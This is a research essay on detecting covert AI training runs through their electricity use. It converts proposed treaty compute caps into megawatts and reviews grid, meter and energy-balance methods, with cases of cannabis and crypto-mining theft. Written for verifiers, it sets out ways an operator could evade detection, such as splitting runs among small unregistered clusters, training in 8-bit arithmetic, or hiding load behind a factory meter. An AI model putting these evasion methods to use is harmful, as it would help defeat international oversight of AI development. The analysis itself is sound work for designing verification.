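# Whether the power supply of a covert AI training run can escape detection

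## What a covert training run is and who would look for its power supply

An AI model acquires its abilities during training, when thousands of specialised chips process a large body of data and repeatedly adjust the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, so people who want governments to restrain dangerous AI development often propose an international agreement that forbids any run above a certain number of FLOP.

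The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has published a detailed draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. This limit is low enough to ban a run the size of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1's, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about 4 × 10²⁴. Other proposals set the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). No such cap is in force, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for one does not yet exist. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown of frontier AI development, and the executive who had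 proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

A cap is of little use to its members unless they can find out who is breaking it, and one way to do so is to monitor electricity use. A training run keeps its chips busy day and night for weeks or months, because every idle hour either delays the result or forces the operator to find more chips. As Parshall (2026) points out in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, running the chips only half the time in effect halves their number. Most businesses close at night, so a load (the electric power a site draws at a given moment) that hardly changes around the clock is somewhat unusual. Because the chips do no mechanical work, nearly all the electricity that enters the building also turns into heat,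 which cooling equipment has to carry outdoors.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An average American household draws about 1.2 kilowatts, so the site uses as much power as about 8,000 homes.

Tracking the chips would be more direct, but the records are incomplete. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Those chips would still need power to train a model, wherever they are.

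### Covert runs and open breakout

A covert run is an AI training run above the agreed limit that its operator carries out while pretending to comply. For example, a company might declare three data centres to inspectors and train a forbidden model in an undeclared fourth. Open breakout means openly breaking or leaving the agreement and training as fast as possible. A government might announce that it no longer considers itself bound, then train the forbidden model in its declared data centres.

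For a government in open breakout, power is a matter of engineering and money. It can draw on any plant it controls and buy generators from any willing seller, and it loses nothing if a satellite photographs the result. The operator of a covert run needs just as much electricity but has to get it without anyone asking what it is for.

A covert run can take place at an undeclared site, or at a declared one under a false description of the work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as separate violations. Parshall draws a similar distinction with two terms from arms control. "Completeness" means that the verifier has accounted for every chip that could train a model, and "correctness" means that the declared chips are doing what their owner says. The search for a hidden power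 supply is mostly a matter of completeness, because the existence of a big load is the first clue at an undeclared site, whereas at a declared data centre such a load is expected and only its fine detail or running total could point to a violation.

### Two kinds of verifier

The verifier is whoever checks compliance, and what it can learn about power depends a great deal on whether it needs permission.

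A foreign intelligence service can use satellites, espionage and public records without asking for access. Wasil and colleagues group these methods under "national technical means", a term from arms control, and include energy monitoring among them. Energy monitoring can be passive, using grid data obtained through espionage, or active, using devices that measure activity on the grid.

Inspectors with rights under the agreement may have all the public evidence too, and they can obtain utility data and enter sites. Arms control agreements are models for how far such rights might go. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, and the chemical weapons inspectorate can carry out "challenge inspections" at short notice when a member suspects a violation.

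The two kinds of verifier depend on each other. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to plan its nuclear inspections, and that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own efforts. They would leave espionage to states, because an international agency allowed to spy would create new intelligence risks for its members.

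Researchers disagree somewhat about how useful power monitoring is to an outsider. Koopmanschap and Barten class it as a method that requires the utility's cooperation, which limits its use against a hostile state. Wasil and colleagues' answer is espionage, but that would probably solve only part of the problem. A spy might copy the load records of one region or one year, but finding a site in an unknown location requires current records from the whole country.

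Inspectors face a version of the same problem when the violator is a government. A private company that trains in secret normally buys its power from a utility and gets its building permit from a public authority, and it controls neither. Both keep records for their own purposes, and a government enforcing the cap can demand them. Parshall's study of the American grid covers this situation and concludes that monitoring can often detect illicit sites of 25 kilowatts and up, the load of about 16 H100 chips with their cooling. The conclusion holds for "the domestic case", where the verifier can trust the readings from the grid and from customers' meters.

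That trust has no basis where the state owns the utilities and issues the permits. The meter readings, connection file and construction permit all come from the party under suspicion, which can omit an entry or withhold the records entirely. It has less control over what a satellite can photograph and what its foreign suppliers know.

A state's refusal to share grid data would not prove that it is hiding a training run. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a state that will not cooperate has something to hide, but a refusal to share grid data could more easily have an innocent explanation. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that electrical infrastructure is strategically valuable in itself, so a state that reveals its structure gives up some security. A compliant government could have good reason not to give a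 rival the location of every major load in the country.

They suggest that a secure computing system could get round this by comparing the state's declarations about its grid with the verifier's own estimates, without showing either side the other's data. They also warn that the verifier might shape its questions to extract more than the state agreed to reveal, and that the state might work out from the exchange how much foreign intelligence already knows.

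Wasil and colleagues offer a more encouraging precedent, in which economists compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and inferred that the growth figures were exaggerated. But that method needs energy figures that are more reliable than the figures being checked, and a state hiding a training run would have good reason to falsify its energy figures first.

### From a load to a violation

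Evidence about power might show a verifier that a large load exists, that the load is computing, or that the computing is forbidden training. These are separate findings, and a verifier who establishes one can easily assume the next without evidence.

The easiest fact to establish is that a large load exists. Utilities know their big customers, and satellites reliably detect data centres above roughly 10 megawatts.

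It is harder to tell whether the load is computing. A customer that draws 10 megawatts day and night could be a smelter, a chip factory, a paper mill, a chemical plant or a large hospital campus, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the size of the load alone cannot identify an AI site. The customer could also be a cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary data centre. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) cited an estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI, though that share has presumably fallen since. They thought satellite images were unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others.

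To show forbidden training, the verifier has to establish that the chips are training a model rather than running a finished one for its users (inference), and that the run exceeds the cap. Until recently, researchers were pessimistic about using power data to establish even the first of these. Harack and colleagues wrote that detailed measurements from equipment inside a data centre could not yet reliably show what kind of work the centre was doing, even if the operator did not try to hide it.

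*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) improves on that, so far in simulation. In conventional training all the chips work in synchronised steps, and the power draw of the whole facility rises and falls with them. The paper's program tracks this rhythm as it drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator had declared as inference but whose power draw the operator did not disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of the eight hiding strategies tested could defeat the program, and it did so in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day the program still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, and in small-scale training the disguise required 93 to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

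This is a tool for inspectors, though, because it needs a fast meter on the supply of a facility that somebody has already found. The smart meters on most American commercial premises record only every 15 minutes or every hour. The method also doesn't show how big the run is. To estimate that, Wasil and colleagues would convert the total energy a data centre receives into an approximate number of operations, but they warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. A foreign intelligence service watching from outside will seldom have either kind of measurement. It may learn that a load exists and perhaps that the building is a data centre, but to learn more it would probably need a human source, access to the operator's computers, or an inspection.

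### What the verification proposals say about power

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements and found that five included power monitoring as a way to locate hidden sites. Wasil and colleagues were early to suggest the idea, listing energy monitoring as one of their ten methods in 2024 and calling for further research on how to turn energy readings into estimates of computation. They acknowledged that a violator might pass a data centre off as another kind of high-energy facility, or spread the chips over several smaller sites.

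Scher and Thiergart considered smaller sites later that year. They list power grid analysis as one way intelligence agencies could find undisclosed data centres, but in an appendix entitled "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers" they doubt that it would achieve much. Distributed training lets an operator split one run among data centres in different places. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too small to be a useful signal. The computing that chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, on the estimate they use. They think a search for data centres may work if the agreement has to catch only sites with more than 50,000 chips. For smaller sites, they would rather track chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the advanced ones.

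Whether 6 megawatts is small depends on who is looking. It is hard to detect for a foreign intelligence service that has only satellite images and some stolen records, and Scher and Thiergart are writing about well-resourced states. A utility engineer would see a large load, because the local lines that carry electricity from an American substation to its customers typically carry about 6 megawatts each, on Parshall's figures, so the site would take up an entire line. Much of the disagreement between the sceptical appendix and the optimistic grid study comes from this difference in who holds the meter data. The scepticism still largely holds for a state that controls its own grid.

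Harack and colleagues write that if an agreement requires states to declare their data centres, even very coarse information about electricity use can help check the declarations for omissions, although it reveals very little about what the computers are doing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists power monitoring among many ways to locate existing chips, along with supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Intelligence agencies and domestic police forces would do this work, so a cooperative government would search its own territory using its own utilities' records.

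Baker and colleagues are the notable exception, because they measure power only inside data centres the verifier already knows about. If the chips there use more electricity than the declared work should need, some of the work has gone undeclared. To find hidden sites, they rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, national intelligence and a documented chain of custody for chips. They treat satellite images and inspections of suspect buildings only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. They still see some value in such methods, since evasion takes contractors and staff, any of whom may talk. The same reasoning would apply to a hidden power supply, which somebody has to build and maintain.

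Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the limit on computing is lowered. They judge that a verifier can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents that nobody is hiding, but cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. If the agreement kept all new chips under control, the verifier would have to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began.

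## Converting a training run into megawatts and months

A treaty limit is a number of FLOP, but a utility's records are in kilowatt-hours. To judge whether anyone would notice the power supply of a covert run, a verifier first has to work out how big the supply must be. Two formulas do most of the work. The first gives the size of the run:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

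Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that training actually achieves, and it falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Time is how long the chips run, in seconds. The second formula gives the load:

site power = number of chips × power per chip

Power per chip covers the chip itself and its share of everything else on the site, including the rest of the server and the cooling. Multiplying site power by time gives the energy used, and combining the two formulas gives:

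energy = training compute × power per chip ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

For a given type of chip, a training run of a given size in FLOP uses the same amount of electricity however many chips the operator has. Twice as many chips draw twice the load for half as long. A limit in FLOP therefore corresponds to a fixed quantity of energy, and the operator can only choose how fast to draw it.

### A worked example with the H100

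An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual basis for comparing AI chips. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 396 trillion per second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 70 million chip-hours.

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, but Parshall estimates about 1.6 kilowatts per chip at the meter. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 per chip. Real jobs average roughly 80% of that rating, or about 1 kilowatt. Cooling adds 30 to 110%, and Parshall assumes 60%. Epoch AI multiplies the chip's 700 watts by 1.82 to account for the other computing equipment, then by the ratio of the site's total power to its computing power. With a ratio of 1.2 to 1.4, typical of large AI sites, this gives 1.5 to 1.8 kilowatts at peak. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, is lower, at 1 kilowatt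 per chip, because it roughly matches the servers without their cooling.

At 1.6 kilowatts per chip, 70 million chip-hours takes about 112 gigawatt-hours, as much as 10,700 average American homes use in a year. A 100-megawatt site would draw that in 47 days, and a 10-megawatt site in about 1.3 years. The same run would take about 86 gigawatt-hours with the most efficient cooling systems and about 150 at the top of Parshall's range.

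### What the proposed limits mean in energy

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement sets its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, and three of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also specify one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10²⁵ as an example of an initial ceiling. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre) both put the ban at 10²⁷ and require a licence from 10²⁵. None of the four sets its ban at 10²⁶. By Epoch AI's count, the first model above that size was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and on current trends there will be about 30 by the start of 2027.

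The table shows how long a run of each size would take on H100s, with the assumptions of the worked example.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Ban proposed at this level | Energy | 3 MW (1,900 H100s) | 10 MW (6,250) | 30 MW (19,000) | 100 MW (62,500) | 1,000 MW (625,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | 1.1 GWh | 16 days | 4.7 days | 37 hours | 11 hours | 1 hour |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 11 GWh | 5 months | 47 days | 16 days | 4.7 days | 11 hours |
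| 10²⁶ | none | 112 GWh | 4.3 years | 1.3 years | 5 months | 47 days | 4.7 days |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 1,120 GWh | 43 years | 13 years | 4.3 years | 1.3 years | 47 days |

The size of the load a verifier has to look for depends largely on the compute limit. Breaking a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP with H100s takes roughly 100 megawatts, because a 10-megawatt site would need about 13 years and the run would be obsolete long before it finished. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far harder to enforce by monitoring power, because a 3-megawatt site can break it in 16 days, so the run could be over before the utility's next monthly meter reading.

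The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets an even lower limit for models trained before it takes effect. It bans further training of these models above 10²³ FLOP, because developers have released many powerful models for anyone to download. That much training takes only about 112 megawatt-hours, or 100 kilowatts for 47 days. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 kilowatts is a typical load for a mid-size commercial customer, and that there are millions of such customers.

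Two of the proposals also cap how fast a single cluster of chips may compute, and these caps convert directly into power. Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second equals about 10,000 H100s at peak speed, which draw about 16 megawatts. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher, or about 160 megawatts. A verifier who measures power draw can check a cap on speed more easily than a cap on total FLOP, because a single reading is relevant evidence even if nobody knows when the run began.

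### How the type of chip changes the load

The table assumes H100s, which went on sale in 2022. Newer chips do more computing for the same electricity. By Parshall's figures, an air-cooled server with eight chips from Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, draws about 18 kilowatts at the meter and does the work of about 18 H100s, or 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. A liquid-cooled Blackwell server needs about 0.66 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, roughly half the rating of an H100 server. On the same assumptions about cooling and actual use, it draws about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the meter, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 59 gigawatt-hours instead of 112.

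Estimates for whole sites suggest a smaller saving. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a Memphis site that uses mainly Nvidia chips, has 946 megawatts of electrical power for computing equipment equivalent to 1.11 million H100s. This is 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, about a third less than the power per chip in an H100 server. The saving is probably smaller partly because site totals include network and storage equipment, which a single server's rating leaves out. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, uses the company's own chips and needs about 1.27 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, no better than the H100.

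Chinese chips need more energy for the same training run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's Ascend chips and 170 megawatts of electricity to run them, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling. On those figures, a 10²⁶ run would take nearly 190 gigawatt-hours, more than three times as much as on liquid-cooled Blackwell servers. A covert run in China might not use Chinese chips, though. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025.

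| Chips | Computing equipment, kW per H100-equivalent | At the meter, kW | Energy for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 1.28 | 1.6 | 112 GWh |
| Blackwell server, air-cooled | 0.8 | 1.0 | 70 GWh |
| Blackwell server, liquid-cooled | 0.66 | 0.85 | 59 GWh |
| Colossus 2, whole site | 0.85 | 1.1 | 76 GWh |
| Huawei Horinger, whole site | 2.1 | 2.7 | 190 GWh |

The third column applies Parshall's assumptions (80% of rated power, plus 60% for cooling) to every row, which probably overstates the cooling at the large sites.

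The power rating of an individual chip is a poor guide to how much power a training run needs. Nvidia has reportedly raised the rating of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts per chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. That is more than three times the H100's rating, but each Rubin chip also does far more work. Computing per watt is a better guide, and Epoch AI says it has improved by roughly 40% a year among leading chips. Its comparison of two Nvidia chips, the A100 of 2020 and the B200 of 2024, shows a threefold gain in four years, or about 32% a year. At either rate, the power needed for a run of a given size halves every two to two and a half years, provided the operator can get the latest chips.

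### Why Parshall's estimate is half as large

Parshall calculates that finishing a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two years (740 days) requires roughly 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. According to the first table, the same run would take more than four years at a 30-megawatt site. Both calculations use H100s at 40% utilisation, and the difference comes from the arithmetic.

As a rough rule, halving the number of bits used to represent each number makes a chip twice as fast but less precise. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, twice its 16-bit peak. Parshall uses 40% of the 8-bit peak, about 792 trillion operations per second, which is 80% of the 16-bit peak and far above what 16-bit training reaches. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, completing the same run in the same time needs about 40,000 H100s and 64 megawatts.

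The lower estimate could be right for an operator who trains in 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues also assume 8-bit training, at 50% utilisation, and call this "realistic but optimistic". But 40% utilisation is harder to reach in 8-bit than in 16-bit, because the chips calculate faster while the network between them does not. Parshall's estimate also assumes that the chips never stop. A 10²⁷ run on H100s in two years therefore probably needs between 32 and 64 megawatts.

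The rules for counting FLOP don't remove this advantage. Under the draft agreement, an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, so an operator who trains in 8-bit arithmetic reaches the limit after the same number of operations but may use only half the electricity.

A verifier who wants to be sure not to miss a site should plan for the lower figure, and probably for one lower still. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use only about 30 gigawatt-hours if the operator combined liquid-cooled Blackwell servers with 8-bit training at 40% utilisation. A 10-megawatt site could finish it in four months. A 3-megawatt site could finish it in a little over 13 months, compared with more than four years in the first table.

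### The size of declared sites in 2026

The largest AI data centres are far bigger than anything a covert operator would need. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. These figures cover only the computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 40% at peak. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft plans to complete a site of about 2,263 megawatts in Wisconsin in 2028. The record for data centre power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

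Colossus 2 could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in less than a month if its owner devoted the whole site to a single run at 40% utilisation. Owners normally divide such sites among many jobs, but a government in open breakout could order them to run just one. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though developers of newer models may have exceeded it without publishing a figure. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cluster that trained Grok 4 at about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By the formulas, that run would have needed roughly 160 megawatts for five months.

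The size of these sites also limits what an outsider can learn about them. Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's computing power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle, the range is about 740 to 1,450 megawatts. An extra 100 megawatts inside a declared site of that size would fall within the margin of error, so only a meter or an inspection could reveal it.

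### What the calculation leaves out

The formulas describe one successful run at a steady average load. An actual project would use more electricity and need a supply larger than its average load. The 96 large sites that Epoch AI tracks typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A similar site that averaged 10 megawatts would need a supply of about 12 to 17 megawatts.

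Experiments are probably the largest omission from the first table. Developers test designs and training data on smaller models before they start a large run. Epoch AI estimated that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A covert project that followed the same pattern would use more than twice the energy in the table. It might need less because it could copy published methods. It could also conduct runs of up to 10²² FLOP openly, although the draft agreement restricts the research itself too.

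Some runs also fail. A fault can force the operator to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since, and a bad design choice can waste the whole run.

After the first and usually longest stage of training, developers train the model further on selected examples or reward it for good answers, which adds to the computation. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and DeepSeek-R1, which the company built by training V3 further, at about 4 × 10²⁴. On these rounded figures, the later training added about a third.

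An operator would normally do most of this extra work on the same chips, before and after the main run. The work therefore adds more to how long the operator has to hide the power use than to how many megawatts they have to hide.

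## Grid power and what utility data reveals

The simplest way to power a covert site is to connect it to the public grid and pay the bill, because the operator then needs no generators or fuel. But the utility meters the site, and the load also shows up in readings further up the grid.

### From the power plant to the meter

Parshall describes the American grid as a hierarchy in which the flow of power divides at each level. Between 12,000 and 15,000 plants feed high-voltage transmission lines. Substations lower the voltage in stages, ending at some 60,000 distribution substations. From there, about 200,000 local lines, called feeders, run to transformers near the customers, and each customer has a meter. Apart from losses of a few percent, the power that enters a level also leaves it, so a load appears at every level above it, but as a smaller share of the total at each higher level.

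The table compares two sites. One has 16 H100s and draws about 26 kilowatts with its cooling. The other draws 10 megawatts.

| Level | Typical load | What measures it | Share of a 26 kW site | Share of a 10 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission line | Tens of MW to over 1,000 MW | Billing meters where regional grids meet, accurate to 0.1–0.5% | 0.1% or less | 1% to tens of percent |
| Distribution substation | 10–100 MW | Relays on the feeders that leave it | 0.03–0.3% | 10–100% |
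| Feeder | About 6 MW | A protective relay, accurate to about 6–18 kW on each of three wires | About 0.4% | More than the whole feeder |
| Transformer serving homes | 25–50 kW | A meter in some countries, including China | Half to more than all | Not possible |
| Customer | Varies | A billing meter, accurate to 0.1–0.2% for most large customers | All | All |

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let anyone own up to 16 H100-equivalents without registering them, so an operator could divide a run among many unregistered clusters of that size. By Parshall's figures, which assume 8-bit training, about 130 such clusters could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two years. Together they would draw about 3.4 megawatts, but each cluster's meter would show no more than 26 kilowatts.

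To notice a new load, a utility needs consistent readings more than accurate ones. A meter that always reads 1% low shows a 26-kilowatt load as 25.7 kilowatts, which is just as noticeable. Parshall compared two meters on either side of a transformer at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and found that they agreed to within about 0.02% of the load, about 25 times better than their rated accuracy. Ordinary variation in the other loads on the line, rather than meter error, obscures a small site.

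Parshall measured this by adding a 26-kilowatt load at random times to recordings from three Caltech meters and running a program that looks for sudden changes in the average. At the supply to one building, which carries about 250 kilovolt-amperes (a unit close to the kilowatt), the program detected at least 98% of the switch-ons, with at most 2.5 false alarms a week. On a part of the campus network about five times as large, it detected at most 24%, and only on a sensitive setting that produced up to 21 false alarms a week. At the main supply to the campus, which carries about as much as an ordinary feeder, it did no better than chance. All these results are for the least favourable wiring.

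Feeder readings are a poor way to search a country for 16-chip sites. Even one false alarm per feeder per day would add up to about 6 million a month across the United States. A site of several megawatts would be easier to find, because the utility would have to plan for it.

### A small site on its own meter

The customer's own meter is a better place to look. About 85% of American commercial meters are smart meters, which record usage often enough to calculate the average load and the load factor (average load divided by peak load).

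Parshall thinks even the smallest site is unlikely to be in a home. Such a site would draw 26 kilowatts, about 20 times as much as an average household, and could overload the transformer that serves the street. It would probably also need a second air-conditioning unit that runs all year.

A 26-kilowatt load is not unusual for a business. Parshall estimates that 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, or 16%, average more than 25 kilowatts. But a business typically has a load factor around 0.5, while a site that trains without interruption has one close to 1. Among 796 buildings with measured data, Parshall found only 6 that average more than 50 kilowatts and have a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a simulation of the national building stock, practically none met both conditions.

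Neither source is ideal, because the measured buildings are mostly universities and public buildings, and the simulated ones have sharper peaks than real ones. If the measured share were typical, about 3,700 American buildings above 50 kilowatts would draw power as steadily as a training site. The number would be about 7,100 if the same share held for all buildings above 25 kilowatts. Inspectors with access to the data could work through a list of that length.

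But the list could easily grow. It leaves out factories, which have about a million meters, and many factories run day and night. A real training site might also fall short of 0.9. Large AI sites typically run well below their full capacity, and a threshold low enough to include them would flag many more ordinary buildings. Even a modest change to the test, counting any building that exceeded 0.9 in at least one month of the year, raises the number flagged from 6 to 32 of the 796 measured.

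A larger site has far fewer buildings to blend in with. According to the 2018 federal survey that Parshall uses, about 8,000 commercial buildings drew more than 1 megawatt on average, and the largest in the sample averaged 13 megawatts. Many factories and newer data centres use more than that, but a utility normally knows what its biggest customers do.

### Finding electricity that no meter records

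An operator who bypasses the meter does not appear in the customer records. Utilities can look for this with an energy balance, which compares the power sent down a line with the total recorded by the customers' meters on it. The difference consists of losses in the wires and transformers, meter errors, and unrecorded use.

Parshall tried an energy balance on part of the Caltech network. The imbalance typically changed by only 3.6 to 5.3 kilowatts from one reading to the next, so a 26-kilowatt load switching on was five to seven times larger than the usual change. But about once a day, ordinary equipment caused a jump of 19 to 24 kilowatts, nearly as large as the one from the site.

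This balance can reveal a change in load, but not a load that was there from the start. To balance the figures, Parshall had to subtract a constant of about 77 kilowatts for losses and any steady unrecorded use. A site already running when the measurements began would be part of that constant until it stopped or restarted. Parshall also had to scale one meter's reading by 0.58 and could not explain why. A public feeder would be harder to balance because it may have more than a thousand customer meters, which record less often and whose clocks are not quite synchronized.

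To find a load that was there from the start, a utility has to estimate its normal losses and check whether the actual losses are higher. This doesn't work for a whole country. In Britain, the uncertainty in annual losses is about 0.15 to 0.3% of all electricity distributed, which is far more than any single site uses. The method works better for a neighbourhood. China's state grid company compares the electricity supplied to each local transformer with the readings from the customers' meters below it, and treats a monthly loss above 7% as a problem. Parshall calculates that a stolen load of 26 kilowatts would push the loss over that limit at any transformer that supplies less than about 650 kilowatts on average and normally loses 3%.

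An energy balance compares the electricity supplied to an area with the electricity billed there, so it cannot find a site that pays for its power, because the site's use counts in both totals. Only the site's own meter data would show its unusual pattern of use. If the site is behind a factory's meter, neither method can separate its use from the factory's.

### What utilities have found in practice

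Utilities have been looking for hidden loads for decades, mostly cannabis farms and, more recently, cryptocurrency mines. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from the public utility, BC Hydro. That is an average of 97 megawatts, enough for H100s to finish a 10²⁶ run in about three and a half weeks with 8-bit training. The stolen power was only 1.6% of the utility's sales and about a seventh of the line losses that hid it. Parshall estimates from the typical number of lamps that 3,000 to 4,800 sites were stealing power, or 1,200 to 1,700 if each also used a lot of power for ventilation and cooling. Between 2006 and 2010, BC Hydro recorded only 430 to 594 cases a year.

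The utility then installed smart meters and set up 9,116 measuring points to balance every feeder. It says theft fell by more than 80%, although an opposition critic disputed its figures. Theft had been declining since 2012, and the feeder balance came into use only in 2015, so the smart meters and the analysis of their data probably account for most of the drop. Even after an 80% cut, about 19 megawatts of theft would have remained.

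Sacramento's municipal utility has sent the police lists of customers who use a lot of electricity. According to filings in a lawsuit over the practice, the threshold for inclusion fell from 7,000 to 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month between 2014 and 2023. The lower threshold equals an average draw of 3.8 kilowatts, and a 16-chip site draws about seven times as much. A threshold like this is useful mainly for screening homes, because many businesses exceed it.

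In Malaysia, the national utility detected 5,133 power thefts of all kinds through smart meters from 2021 to 2025, and the annual number rose from 379 to 1,900 as it installed more meters. But the German broadcaster DW reports that the utility found 13,827 premises mining cryptocurrency with illegal power between 2020 and August 2025, at a cost of more than $1 billion. Most of those cases must therefore have been found in other ways. The utility also uses meters on local transformers, drones, handheld thermal devices and checks for tampering.

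Kuwait's 2025 crackdown on cryptocurrency mining involved far more power in one place. Arab Times' *100 homes in Al-Wafra caught using power for crypto mining* describes how the electricity ministry identified about 100 homes whose use was abnormally high and hardly varied between day and night or between seasons. Some used more than 100,000 kilowatt-hours in March 2025, an average of about 134 kilowatts. After raids in April, the load on the area's main transformer stations fell from 85 to 36 megawatts, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait saves 15M dinars in energy costs with crypto mining crackdown* (2025).

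The 100 homes probably do not explain the whole 49-megawatt drop, since they would account for only about 13 megawatts if each had drawn 134 kilowatts. Other miners may have switched off when they heard about the raids. Miners were apparently using tens of megawatts in one residential area before the government acted, and by then a power crisis had already caused blackouts. In Reuters' *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025), a former member of the country's communications regulator blames cheap electricity, a lack of oversight and the absence of any law on mining.

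Engineers in the Russian republic of Dagestan ran a more direct test by cutting off the internet in two villages without warning. The load on the grid fell by 3.2 megawatts, about what 900 mining machines draw. The same test would reveal less about AI training, which can continue without an outside connection if all the chips are in one place.

Utilities also rely heavily on people to detect electricity theft. In Britain in 2013, before most homes had smart meters, only 8% of five suppliers' leads came from data analysis. Meter readers supplied 26%, and tip-offs, the police and other sources supplied 24%.

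Nearly all these customers were stealing electricity or running a business on a household tariff, which cost the utility money and gave it its own reason to look for them. A covert operator who has a commercial account and pays every bill gives the utility no such reason. Parshall concludes that the utility would find such a site only if a regulator asked it to search.

### Bitcoin mining in China after the ban

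China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021. Mining computers, like AI chips during training, run around the clock, and the authorities had several ways to find them. According to Parshall, the national planning agency ordered an analysis of abnormal electricity use, the state grid company in Sichuan flagged 26 mining projects for closure, and officials in Jiangsu province traced 4,502 internet addresses from their traffic.

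Many miners carried on regardless. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) shows China's share of the world's Bitcoin computing falling to almost nothing in July and August 2021, then jumping to 22.29% in September and remaining at 21.11% in January 2022. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month, so the Cambridge researchers think many miners had never stopped and had only made their machines appear to be abroad. This practice also makes every country's share somewhat uncertain.

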